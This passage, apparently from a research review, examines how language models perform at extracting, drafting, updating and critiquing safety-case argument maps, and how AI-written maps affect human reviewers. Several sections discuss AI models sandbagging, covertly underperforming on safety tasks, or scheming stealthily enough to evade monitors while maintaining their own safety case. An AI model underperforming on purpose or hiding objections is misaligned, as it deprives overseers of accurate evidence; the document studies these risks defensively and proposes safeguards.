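Researchers have tried most parts of this work separately, usually on safety cases for cars, drones or medical devices. They used models that are old by late 2026, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a better model would not remove the difficulties that come from missing information or the lack of an agreed right answer.

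### Extracting claims

Software can check the logic of a safety case only if the claims are in a form it can process. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini Pro converted 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases into such a form. Each claim became a triple of subject, verb and object, such as (system, meets, requirement). The model then turned each triple back into English for comparison with the original.

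The new English version matched the original for 101 claims and differed slightly but kept the meaning for 148. The other 36 (about 13%) had changed or lost some of their meaning. A common reason was that a triple has little room for qualifications. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". In an AI safety case, the same kind of error could turn "the model lacks top human-level stealth" into "the model lacks stealth", a much stronger claim than DeepMind made.

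An error rate of 13% adds up quickly. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the claims in a 20-claim fragment keep their meaning is:

(249 ÷ 285)²⁰ ≈ 0.07

An average fragment of this size would contain two or three damaged claims. Even the seven numbered claims in DeepMind's argument would all be converted without damage only 39% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, because long and complicated claims are harder to convert. A fragment of short, simple claims would do much better than 7%, and one full of conditions and exceptions would do worse.

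Translating a claim back into English can also hide an error. One original claim was only the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", so the model had to supply a verb. Suppose the phrase meant that somebody had performed the assessment, but the model recorded that the assessment was adequate. The new English version would repeat that error, yet look like a reasonable reading of the original, so the true number of errors may be higher than 36.

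Bloomfield recommends leaving phrases and complex sentences for a person to check and using a format that can hold more detail than a triple. Trying to convert claims is also useful because a claim that is hard to convert may need attention anyway.

The test was easier than real extraction in one respect, because somebody had already picked out the claims. A reviewer who starts from a research paper and a model card also needs the model to find the claims, and translating back can't reveal any that it missed.

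### Filling in templates

A safety case template contains claims with blanks for the details of the system, such as X in "Hazard X has been mitigated". It also shows which branches are optional and which ones the author should repeat for every hazard. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) expressed templates as logical rules and used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill them in. The models could produce cases that followed the templates, but they handled some of the relationships between elements poorly and performed worse than human experts.

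Filling in a template is also only a small part of writing a safety case. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang worked on the part of a self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go. They first wrote a safety case by hand, which involved identifying the hazards, deriving safety requirements and producing sixteen supporting artefacts. They then gave the artefacts to a language model and asked it to recreate the case. If they had missed a hazard, the model could have produced a tidy map without it.

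A more recent system also searches for the evidence. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that drafts CAE maps for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. Given one legal requirement and a short product description, the agent searches the company's documents, uses what it finds to choose its next search, and writes the map once it rates the evidence as sufficient. It drafted 70 maps covering seven requirements for a system that detects wildfires with cameras and sensors.

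Of the 356 evidence nodes in these maps, 307 (86%) cited a source. These citations would save a reviewer a lot of searching, but Ikhwantri and colleagues did not measure whether the cited documents supported the claims. They interpret the other 49 nodes as a sign of gaps in the company's documentation. The agent could equally have invented some of them because a map of this kind would normally contain such evidence. A reviewer should treat an evidence node without a source as an unsupported claim until somebody produces the document.

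Bloomfield describes a different approach, in which a logic program assembles the map from the reusable theories of Assurance 2.0. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether each theory is right and applies to this system, because assembling the rest of the map is routine. But the program requires claims in logical form, so any errors in converting them would carry over into the map.

### Telling AI-written maps from human ones

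Maps drafted by a model may differ from human ones in ways a reader wouldn't notice. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, trained a program to tell the two apart by the content of the nodes and the links between them. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was about 0.94 out of 1. They also report that the AI-written cases linked claims in a different hierarchical pattern.

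The data make this result hard to interpret. The collection had 217 AI-written cases, all in GSN, but only seven human-written GSN cases. The other 39 human cases came from one drone project and had a different format, so the program may have partly learned to recognise that project. The AI-written cases also had no links until GPT-4o added them during the study, so the unusual structure may come from that step and not from the way models normally write safety cases.

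Ikhwantri and Marijan also compared AI-written cases with human versions of the same cases. The links agreed poorly, with F1 scores of 0.18 for one set of cases and 0.50 for the other. They conclude that the models captured the content more reliably than the structure. The evidence about content is weak, though, because even when they paired each human node with the best available AI node, the average similarity of the texts was about 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

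A wrong link is a serious error in a safety case. For example, moving a GSN assumption one branch to the left changes which claims depend on it. Reviewers of an AI-drafted map should therefore check the arrows as carefully as the text in the boxes. The classifier is more useful for deciding which maps need this attention than for judging quality, and Ikhwantri and Marijan propose it only as a diagnostic tool.

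### Updating a map when the evidence changes

A dynamic safety case changes during the system's life as new evidence comes in. The idea is older than frontier AI. Lee and colleagues cite work on dynamic cases for autonomous machines as well as a 2024 paper on dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes several existing methods. Some use monitors to detect when a running system departs from the assumptions in its safety case. Another, ReASSURE, identifies the parts of the case that an update affects and uses cost labels to decide which evidence to regenerate first.

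Confidence in a map's claims can be updated without a language model. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach measurements from the running system to particular claims. In their example, a simulated driver-assistance function has to recognise traffic cones. Confidence in the relevant claim rises during periods without violations and drops promptly when a violation occurs. They chose this rule over exact Bayesian updating because they value a fast response to danger more than exactness.

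The part of this rule that lowers confidence would work well for an AI safety case. If a monitor caught a model deliberately failing a test, software could immediately lower confidence in the claim that the model had been trying, and in every claim that depends on it. The part that raises confidence is much less convincing when the worry is scheming, because the monitor would record no violations from either a harmless model or a scheming one stealthy enough to evade it. If both are equally likely to go a week without a recorded violation, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a hundred such weeks would give a reviewer no evidence about which kind of model it is.

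It would be safer to let software withdraw support from a claim but require a person to restore it. Brundage and colleagues follow the same principle in proposing that audit findings should lapse when an assumption fails.

Language models might help with changes that no sensor measures, such as a new tool, a new group of users or a new law. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, describes a procedure for this:

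- An engineer gives the model some background on the system and its safety case.
- The engineer describes the change and what the update should achieve.
- The model lists the nodes that the change affects, with its reasons.
- The engineer edits the map.

In preliminary tests, this worked for very constrained changes, such as correcting typographical errors or replacing every copy of one template with another. Viger's team was still testing a wider range of changes in 2025. Viger warns that the model may list irrelevant nodes or leave out critical ones. Leaving out a critical node is worse because the old claim stays on the map and looks current.

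Suppose a developer gives its model a persistent memory. Ordinary software can follow the links from the context box that defines the system and list everything below it. This is reliable, but it finds only the dependencies the author drew. A language model could also flag an unlinked claim that is no longer true, such as one about what the model can learn in a single session. A cautious engineer would check every node either method lists. Odu, Belle and Wang skipped this kind of analysis because they had no driving or simulation data for it, so their Baidu Apollo case is static.

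### Finding defeaters

Models seem better suited to criticising a safety case than to writing one because, as Viger points out, an invented defeater wastes time by raising a false doubt, whereas invented evidence creates false confidence.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reports an early test of GPT-3.5 on two safety cases. One covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams, and the other is a small case about a drone's battery. Human analysts had already listed 123 defeaters for the two cases. The model saw one claim at a time, with no examples and no further information about either system.

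GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in each case and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 altogether. It also suggested five plausible new defeaters for the drone, including that it might use up its battery dodging birds, which attack drones quite often.

The model had trouble with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption, so the ones it missed are more worrying than you would expect from their number. One CERN claim depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. A human analyst had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal from elsewhere might give a false reading. The model accepted the choice of signal and looked for other problems. The equivalent mistake with DeepMind's argument would be to question how the testers ran the stealth evaluations without asking whether low scores show low ability.

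Gohar and Lutz also don't report how many useless defeaters came with the good ones, though they mention that some were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about budget constraints. That number matters because a very long list will match most of the known defeaters but take reviewers longer to read.

In Viger's study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the AI-written defeaters to their safety cases, so they read and rejected about two for each one they kept. They found the suggestions easy to review and especially useful as a check after making their own first pass. In a separate assessment of 171 AI-written defeaters, only about 5% were beyond repair, and about 52% were specific about what the problem was, where it was and why it mattered.

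These percentages depend on who does the rating. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, looked at how far two of the experts agreed about the same set of defeaters. The experts had given separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for "what", "where" and "why". For the "why" part of 75 defeaters about a car's cruise control, they gave the same score 42 times, which is 56%. The scores were distributed as follows:

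| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 19 | 55 |
| Reviewer 2 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

Both reviewers gave mostly 2s, so they would often have agreed by luck. If each had handed out the same scores at random, the expected agreement would be:

(1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) ÷ 75² ≈ 0.57013

Kappa compares the actual agreement with this figure:

kappa = (0.56 − 0.57013) ÷ (1 − 0.57013) ≈ −0.024

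The experts agreed slightly less often than chance would predict about whether a defeater gave a specific and reasonable explanation. They agreed more on "what" (kappa 0.383) and "where" (0.442). For the CERN defeaters, all three kappas were between 0.147 and 0.329. Gohar and Lutz's two reviewers reached 0.81 on an easier question: whether an AI-written defeater matched one on a list.

Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training a program to rate defeaters, using those on which the experts had agreed. They report an average F1 score of 0.84. The program makes the ratings more consistent, but it can't settle the disputed ones because nobody knows which expert was right. A better measure would be whether a defeater led somebody to change the system or the argument.

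### Estimating how many defeaters are missing

A reviewer also wants to know how many defeaters nobody has found. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If a quarter of the fish in a second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

For two lists of defeaters, the formula is:

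N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of defeaters on both, and N is the estimated total. If two models list 25 defeaters each and 15 are the same, they have found 35 between them. The estimate is 25 × 25 ÷ 15, or about 42, which suggests that about seven are missing from both lists. The rough estimate of 20 faults in the EUROCONTROL argument came from the same method, with two human reviewers.

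Bloomfield tried this on lists of defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini Pro had produced for claims from an engineering project called HARDENS. The lists contained about 40 defeaters, and the estimated total was about 70. Bloomfield calls the numbers "not meaningful" but sees in them a hint of a possible approach.

The main problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent. Different companies train their models on many of the same books, papers and websites, so their models tend to list the same objections and miss the same ones. This makes m too large and N too small.

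An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a safety case has 60 defeaters. Half are of a familiar kind, and each model has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other half are obscure, and the chance is only 10%. On average:

| | Familiar | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeaters that exist | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found by each model | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| Found by both models | 19.2 | 0.3 | 19.5 |

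The two models find 34.5 different defeaters between them, and the formula gives a total of 27 × 27 ÷ 19.5, or about 37. The reviewer would conclude that only three are missing, when the real number is about 25. Nearly all the missing defeaters are obscure, and they may include the ones the developer is least prepared for.

Other errors can push the estimate up. In Bloomfield's test, Gemini's list included doubts about the safety case itself, such as whether its logic was clear, while ChatGPT's mostly covered the system. This difference in scope reduces the overlap even if neither model has missed anything within its own scope, so Bloomfield left some categories out of the calculation. The estimate also depends on which defeaters are counted as the same. ChatGPT's list included the risk that an over-abstract model of the system might hide defects, and Gemini's identified a particular model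 as too abstract. In the example with 25 defeaters on each list, counting 10 as shared instead of 15 would raise the estimate from 42 to about 63.

A person and a language model are probably a better pair than two language models, because they are less likely to miss the same problems. In Viger's study with practitioners, about 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If these are shares of all the defeaters found, people found 70 out of every 100, the model found 77, and both found 47. The formula gives a total of about 115, so together they would have missed roughly 15 for every 100 they found. That estimate is likely to be too low, since people and models both find obvious problems more easily.

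A high estimate of N is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that the search is complete. Bloomfield also reports that the models found the general class of the most important defeater but not the defeater itself. Counting the items on a list would not reveal that omission.

### Judging the whole case

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to apply Kelly's four-stage review to published GSN cases. Each model reviewed four cases at each stage, five times with each of three kinds of prompt, for a total of 960 reviews.

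The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were mostly close to 3, but they disagreed about which cases were better. Agreement on individual scores was close to chance, with kappas from −0.16 to 0.15. There were only four cases, all written by experts, so they may not have differed much in quality. The models might still be able to tell a terrible safety case from a good one, but a developer could not rely on one model's score to decide whether a case passes.

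The written comments were more useful than the scores. When the prompt set out the review step by step, the models often found unsupported goals and suggested specific evidence to add. They were generally more helpful about the form of the argument than about whether it was convincing, which is harder to judge and more important.

The models also misread the map. Some reviews mentioned GSN elements that did not exist. In a safety case for a drug pump, two goals had the label G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Gemini reported that neither had any support, although one did. All four models missed some of the duplicate labels and undeveloped goals. An ordinary program can find these every time, so it makes sense to run one first and give the model its results.

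The models also raised false alarms about elements that referred to outside documents, because Yu and colleagues had no access to those documents and could not supply them. A model that reviews an AI safety case would need the evaluation reports as well as the map.

In the study, two assessors agreed on guidelines, and one of them then rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were. Another assessor might have rated them quite differently, given how much the experts disagreed about the cruise control defeaters. The study also doesn't show how many real flaws the models found, since nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these cases.

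Ikhwantri and colleagues used a smaller model for the narrower job of checking whether each piece of evidence supports its claim. The model's best accuracy was 88%, on 24 pairs of statements from an independent audit. However, the negative examples in its training paired evidence with unrelated claims, so it could score well by recognising whether two passages were about the same topic. Reviewers more often face evidence that is on the right topic but too weak to support the claim. The product owner, also a co-author, agreed with only 42% of the predictions they checked from this version.

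In the same study, the product owner and a larger language model rated how well two systems explained their decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The product owner clearly preferred one system, giving it 3.06 and the other 1.94, while the model gave them 3.38 and 3.27. One person's opinion is not a reliable standard, but this is at least a warning that a model may give similar marks to explanations that an expert considers very different.

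### A panel of simulated experts

Some claims in a safety case are predictions, for example that the developer will withdraw a dangerous model quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes asking a panel of language models how likely such claims and their defeaters are to be true. The proposal adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

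The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, which played roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability in every round, and the process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards the panel members whose answers had changed least between rounds. This weighting penalises members even when they change their answers for a good reason.

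The team first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This doesn't require much knowledge about individual events. If the answer to 35% of the questions was "yes", a forecaster who said 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which events were more likely. The panel's forecasts were in fact less extreme than the human ones.

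The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template was to be true. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the defeater that models might scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to bring out their abilities. When the team ran the whole process ten times, the results for each defeater typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

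The small variation shows that the method is repeatable, which is an advantage over a panel of people, but not that the estimates are right. Fifty copies of one model share the same training whatever job titles they are given, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experts. The Metaculus questions also had known answers, but the question of whether evaluators will bias their tasks under pressure does not.

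The paper suggests using the probabilities, together with the likely impact and effort, to decide which defeaters to work on first, but seven estimates within 11 points of each other don't help much with that decision. The paper's suggestion of a mixed panel is more promising, since human experts could question the model's reasons and add information it lacks.

### Newer models

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in the tests above. They would probably make fewer errors in extracting claims and invent fewer nodes, but it is less clear that they would judge fairly.

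*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its regular work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch's regular work includes graphic design and planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Safety reviews were not among the tasks, but a reviewer also has to pick out the few objections that matter.

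Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so. A model that drafted a map should therefore not judge whether the map is good enough or better than a human version. Removing the author's name may not be enough, because a model might recognise its own style.

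The choice of model matters even more when the safety case is about a language model. If the developer uses the same model, or a close relative, to find defeaters, a model that underperforms on the stealth tests could also omit the objection that it might be underperforming. A model from another company would reduce this risk, although shared training data means it would not be fully independent.

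There seem to be no published results on how well current models extract an argument from a full set of company documents, keep a map accurate through several updates, or find known flaws in a frontier safety case. The DeepMind review is an obvious starting point for testing the last of these. Barrett and colleagues published 20 defeaters, only ten of which DeepMind had named, so researchers could give a model the original paper and count how many of the other ten it finds. They would need a model whose training data ended before April 2026, when the review came out, or a new safety case with an unpublished review.

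## What AI-written maps do to human reviewers

Most tests of AI-written maps and defeaters compare the model's output with human work. They don't measure how well people check that output. A fairly accurate map could still lead to a worse review if people read it less critically than they would read a human's draft, or approve it without understanding the argument.

### The NASA survey

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific evidence behind the enthusiasm for AI in certification. They found 14 works on using language models for assurance cases. Seven proposed generating arguments, six generating defeaters, and four translating parts of an argument into formal logic (some proposed more than one). Only eight of the 14 included a study of whether the idea works, and Graydon and Lehman concluded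 that none had shown that it does.

Four studies tested a model's knowledge of notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has. Online manuals contain the answers, so a good score is weak evidence that the model can argue for the safety of a real system. Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. The originals were published before the models' training cut-off, so the models may have been reproducing training data. The originals were also small academic examples that left out much of what aviation standards require.

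Later tests are larger, such as Yu and colleagues' ratings of 960 AI reviews, but they also judge the model's output rather than its effect on people. Graydon and Lehman's more important point is that engineers who used to write the argument would supervise a model instead. This is a different task, and nobody knows how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman identify 14 questions about the effects of this change, including whether people would still notice evidence against the conclusion, look for more evidence when they need it, and argue to the right depth.

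They also doubt that automating only the typing would save a company much, because the hard part of a safety case is the thinking. They suggest comparing language models with cheaper alternatives as well as with unaided people. If a model mostly repeats common patterns of doubt, a printed checklist of those patterns might help reviewers nearly as much.

Their scepticism rests partly on the claim that language models produce text without regard for truth. This is a weaker reason for caution than the question about supervision, because newer models make fewer mistakes. However good the model is, somebody still has to find the mistakes that are left.

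### Effort and understanding

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that the work of building and challenging a safety case is part of its value. People who decide whether to deploy a system have to understand the risks well enough to take responsibility for the decision. Bloomfield takes this requirement from a principle of UK nuclear regulation, which treats a safety case as a way to show that understanding. If a tool produces the safety case without that work, the document can exist even though the people deciding don't understand the risks well enough.

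This isn't an objection to all automation. In a 2025 talk, Bloomfield distinguished between people who struggle and therefore produce a good case, people who produce one despite the struggle, and people who struggle and fail. A tool should ideally remove the effort that teaches nobody anything. Bloomfield's own project built one that assembles maps from reusable theories, and Bloomfield lists five ways such automation could fail:

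- The map is plausible but wrong, and reviewers can't easily detect the errors.
- Nobody has written the theories that the tool needs, so it saves no time.
- Checking a theory takes as much understanding as reviewing the whole case.
- Reviewers receive a finished map and lose the discussion, challenge and unexpected insights that come from working through the argument.
- The map is coherent but has lost contact with how the system operates.

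The second problem seems likely for frontier AI, where there is no accepted theory of when a low test score shows that a model lacks an ability. The Nimrod safety case was written without AI and still had the last problem, as its mistakes about the hot duct showed.

Bloomfield calls the work preliminary, and the evidence for it is indirect, because neither of the two findings below comes from safety reviewers. People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study of office-type work in which people given fluent AI help thought they understood the material well but learned the least.

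The argument also applies more directly to developers than to outside reviewers, who didn't write the case. Reviewers instead have to reconstruct the case's argument from scattered documents, and only some of that work is useful. A reviewer learns very little from finding out which of three documents defines "severe harm", but a lot from deciding whether a set of proxy tasks justifies a claim about real deployment. A model could do the searching and leave the judgment to a person, provided that the map doesn't present the judgment as already made.

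### Reasons to use AI anyway

Unaided reviewers miss many flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. GPT-4, now an old model, could identify certain flaws.

Newer systems find many more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. In all seven they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it is unclear how much a person would have to read to find the 93.

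There is also some evidence that AI-written critiques help human reviewers. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes earlier research in which evaluators who saw AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did alone. In the 2025 talk, Bloomfield also saw value in a second opinion from AI, but warned that lists of AI-written defeaters can overwhelm a reviewer, replace actual thinking and become "somewhat addictive".

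The best reason to use AI may be to keep argument maps up to date, because people often won't do it by hand. An AI-maintained map that flags changed assumptions is better than one nobody has updated, as long as readers can see which parts a person has checked.

### Experiments on people checking AI output

Experiments on code, question answering and medical notes give some idea of how AI-written maps might affect reviewers, though none of them used a safety case. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

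*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Each person gave an answer, questioned a language model they knew was right most of the time, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers were no more accurate overall. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but this finding was exploratory.

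The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time, about 20 minutes of online research to check each of 48 answers from GPT-4. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. AI-written suggestions about what to check didn't help. Ten people with no AI assistance were right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 others.

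A person who reviews an AI-written map is in a similar position. The reviewer has a mostly correct account and access to sources, and expects the account to be right. But the participants were not experts, and they had to choose between two answers. A safety reviewer also has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out.

The closest match to reviewing with AI-written defeaters is probably a code review experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted flaws in short programs and asked 29 professional developers to review them, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. The median review found 50% of the planted flaws either way. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of them on average, so the developers added few of their own. They kept 89% of its comments, many of them about minor issues, and mostly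 looked at the code it had commented on. In total, developers commented on 484 different lines when they reviewed from scratch and 371 when they started from ChatGPT's review.

In a third condition, Tufano and colleagues gave developers a list of every planted flaw and told them that it was AI-written. The developers reported nearly all the flaws but saved no time, because they still had to check each comment. A better AI critic would probably help reviewers report more flaws without making them better at finding the ones it missed. Developers can also test a program by running it, which reviewers can't do with most claims in a safety case.

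Labelling text as AI-written may not make people review it more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some parts were labelled as the work of an AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but their eye movements didn't show a more thorough inspection. The study didn't measure how many faults they found.

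Doctors can catch some AI mistakes in medical notes quite reliably. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors edited AI drafts, one of which described a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Every doctor except the least experienced removed this error. According to *For the record*, a review of studies on automatic note-taking, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but omissions may be particularly hard to spot. A doctor can compare a short note with the patient's record, whereas a safety reviewer may need days to check one evidence node.

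Expertise and motivation also seem to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that US military cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time on an aircraft identification task, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Professional safety reviewers may therefore do better than the freelancers did, but the professionals in the code review experiment still let the AI direct their attention.

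### Faster reviews and missed errors

AI help can slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which showing reviewers AI-written fixes made reviews take 5.5% longer, because reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The extra time disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes for everyone except the code's author.

Faster reviews can also be bad news. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that any figure for time saved needs a figure for missed errors next to it, and gives a simple model of why. A worker who checks a draft takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten minutes to fix it. An error that gets through costs 600 minutes later. The checking time that minimises the total cost is:

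checking time = 5 × ln(believed error rate ÷ 0.0085)

The figure 0.0085 is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. For three cases, this gives:

| Drafts with an error | What the worker believes | Checking time | Drafts whose error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% |

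In the first two rows, a better drafting tool makes the work faster but no safer, because the worker checks less. In the third, the worker trusts the tool too much and looks very efficient while missing ten times as many errors. Real reviewers won't calculate their checking time like this, and Lijo has tested the idea only on AI reviewers. One of them let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of its briefs when told that drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, and in none when told the true rate.

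### When the developer's model maintains the map

A company that writes its own safety case already has a conflict of interest. AI makes the conflict worse because the company can generate twenty maps of the same argument in an afternoon and submit the most convincing one. The reviewer sees only that map and doesn't know what the others contained about sandbagging. The company also writes the model's instructions, and a model told to "summarise the evidence" will produce a different map from one told to "make the strongest case for release".

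A separate concern arises if the model maintaining the map is also the subject of the safety case. DeepMind's inability argument is based on the assumption that the model might have bad goals, so a reviewer who accepts that assumption can't consistently trust the model to maintain the map. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety tasks without disclosing it.

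An objection missing from an AI-written map would be hard to notice because, unlike an invented test result, it has no node that a reviewer can check. The problem is worse if the same model also wrote the evaluation reports that the map links to, because the reviewer would then be checking one AI-written text against another and would need the raw test logs.

At a minimum, the developer should disclose which model worked on the map, what instructions it had and how many versions it produced. The reviewer should also have a model from another company draft a second map from the same documents, and look at where the two differ. Few developers would send unreleased test results to a competitor, so the reviewer could instead run an open-weight model on their own computers, though it would probably be less capable than the developer's model.

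### Which safeguards are worth having

Links from each node to the exact source passage are probably the most basic safeguard, because they make checking easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI was easier than doing the task alone. A link to a 90-page report wouldn't meet that condition, but a quoted sentence beside the claim might.

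Links can't show what the model left out, and all of Litvak's systems missed this kind of error. A partial solution is to list every section of the source documents that no node cites. Bloomfield's tool similarly flags unused evidence. Most of the listed sections will be irrelevant, but an uncited paragraph about a failed evaluation would stand out.

A change log lets a reviewer see when a claim became stronger or a defeater disappeared. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) describes an AI tool for hazard analysis. When its creators applied the tool to itself, the hazards it listed included overwritten log entries and lost links between related items. The model that edits the map should therefore not have permission to edit the log. A person should approve any change that deletes a defeater or removes a qualification, since nobody will read hundreds of routine edits with equal care.

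Asking reviewers to do their own analysis before they see the AI's work has better experimental support, but the results are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* and *AI Watchdog* both cite evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of forcing people to think first all failed. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments committed to an initial answer but still moved towards the model's wrong answers. Reviewers probably need to read the sources and write down specific doubts first, as the DeepMind review team did, rather than just make a quick guess.

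Organisers would have to make sure that safety reviewers write down their doubts before seeing the AI-written map. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously after a randomised trial of two AI policies. Among those under a complete ban, 22.5% admitted to using a language model, often because of workload. The policies made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but because so many reviewers broke the rules, the trial can't show how AI use affects reviews. Organisers of a safety review could withhold the map until a reviewer submits an initial list of doubts, which would be harder to get around than a written rule.

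Telling reviewers what to think about may help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on 214 people reviewing AI-written plans. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. This fits with Assurance 2.0, where a reviewer can ask for the side claim behind each step.

Seeded errors are the only one of these safeguards that measures how well a particular review is going. An independent person adds, say, ten flaws to the map, including some omissions, and keeps a list. If the reviewers find seven of them and 14 real flaws, they have probably found about 70% of the real ones too:

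14 ÷ 0.7 = 20 real flaws, of which six remain

This assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Planting flaws may also keep reviewers alert. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft records, those who had seen it make errors reported checking more thoroughly. The survey can't show that seeing errors caused the extra checking. The organiser must also remove every planted flaw before anyone relies on the map.

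Bloomfield's last test asks the reviewer to defend the conclusion without the tool. A reviewer of the DeepMind case might have to explain why low stealth scores matter, which assumption would change the decision if it were false, and what new evidence would justify withdrawing approval. This takes perhaps an hour and could show that a reviewer has only skimmed the map. It doesn't test whether the argument is right, since a reviewer can understand a bad argument and still believe it.

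### A trial of prose, human-made maps and AI-made maps

A trial could extend the experiment on maps and outlines suggested earlier by adding a third group. Researchers would randomly give reviewers the same safety case as structured prose, a map made by people or a map made by a current model. Everyone would have the source documents and the same time limit. The researchers would plant most of the flaws in the documents before anyone drew a map, so that all three versions start from the same faulty material:

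| Kind of flaw | Example based on the DeepMind argument | Where to plant it |
|---|---|---|
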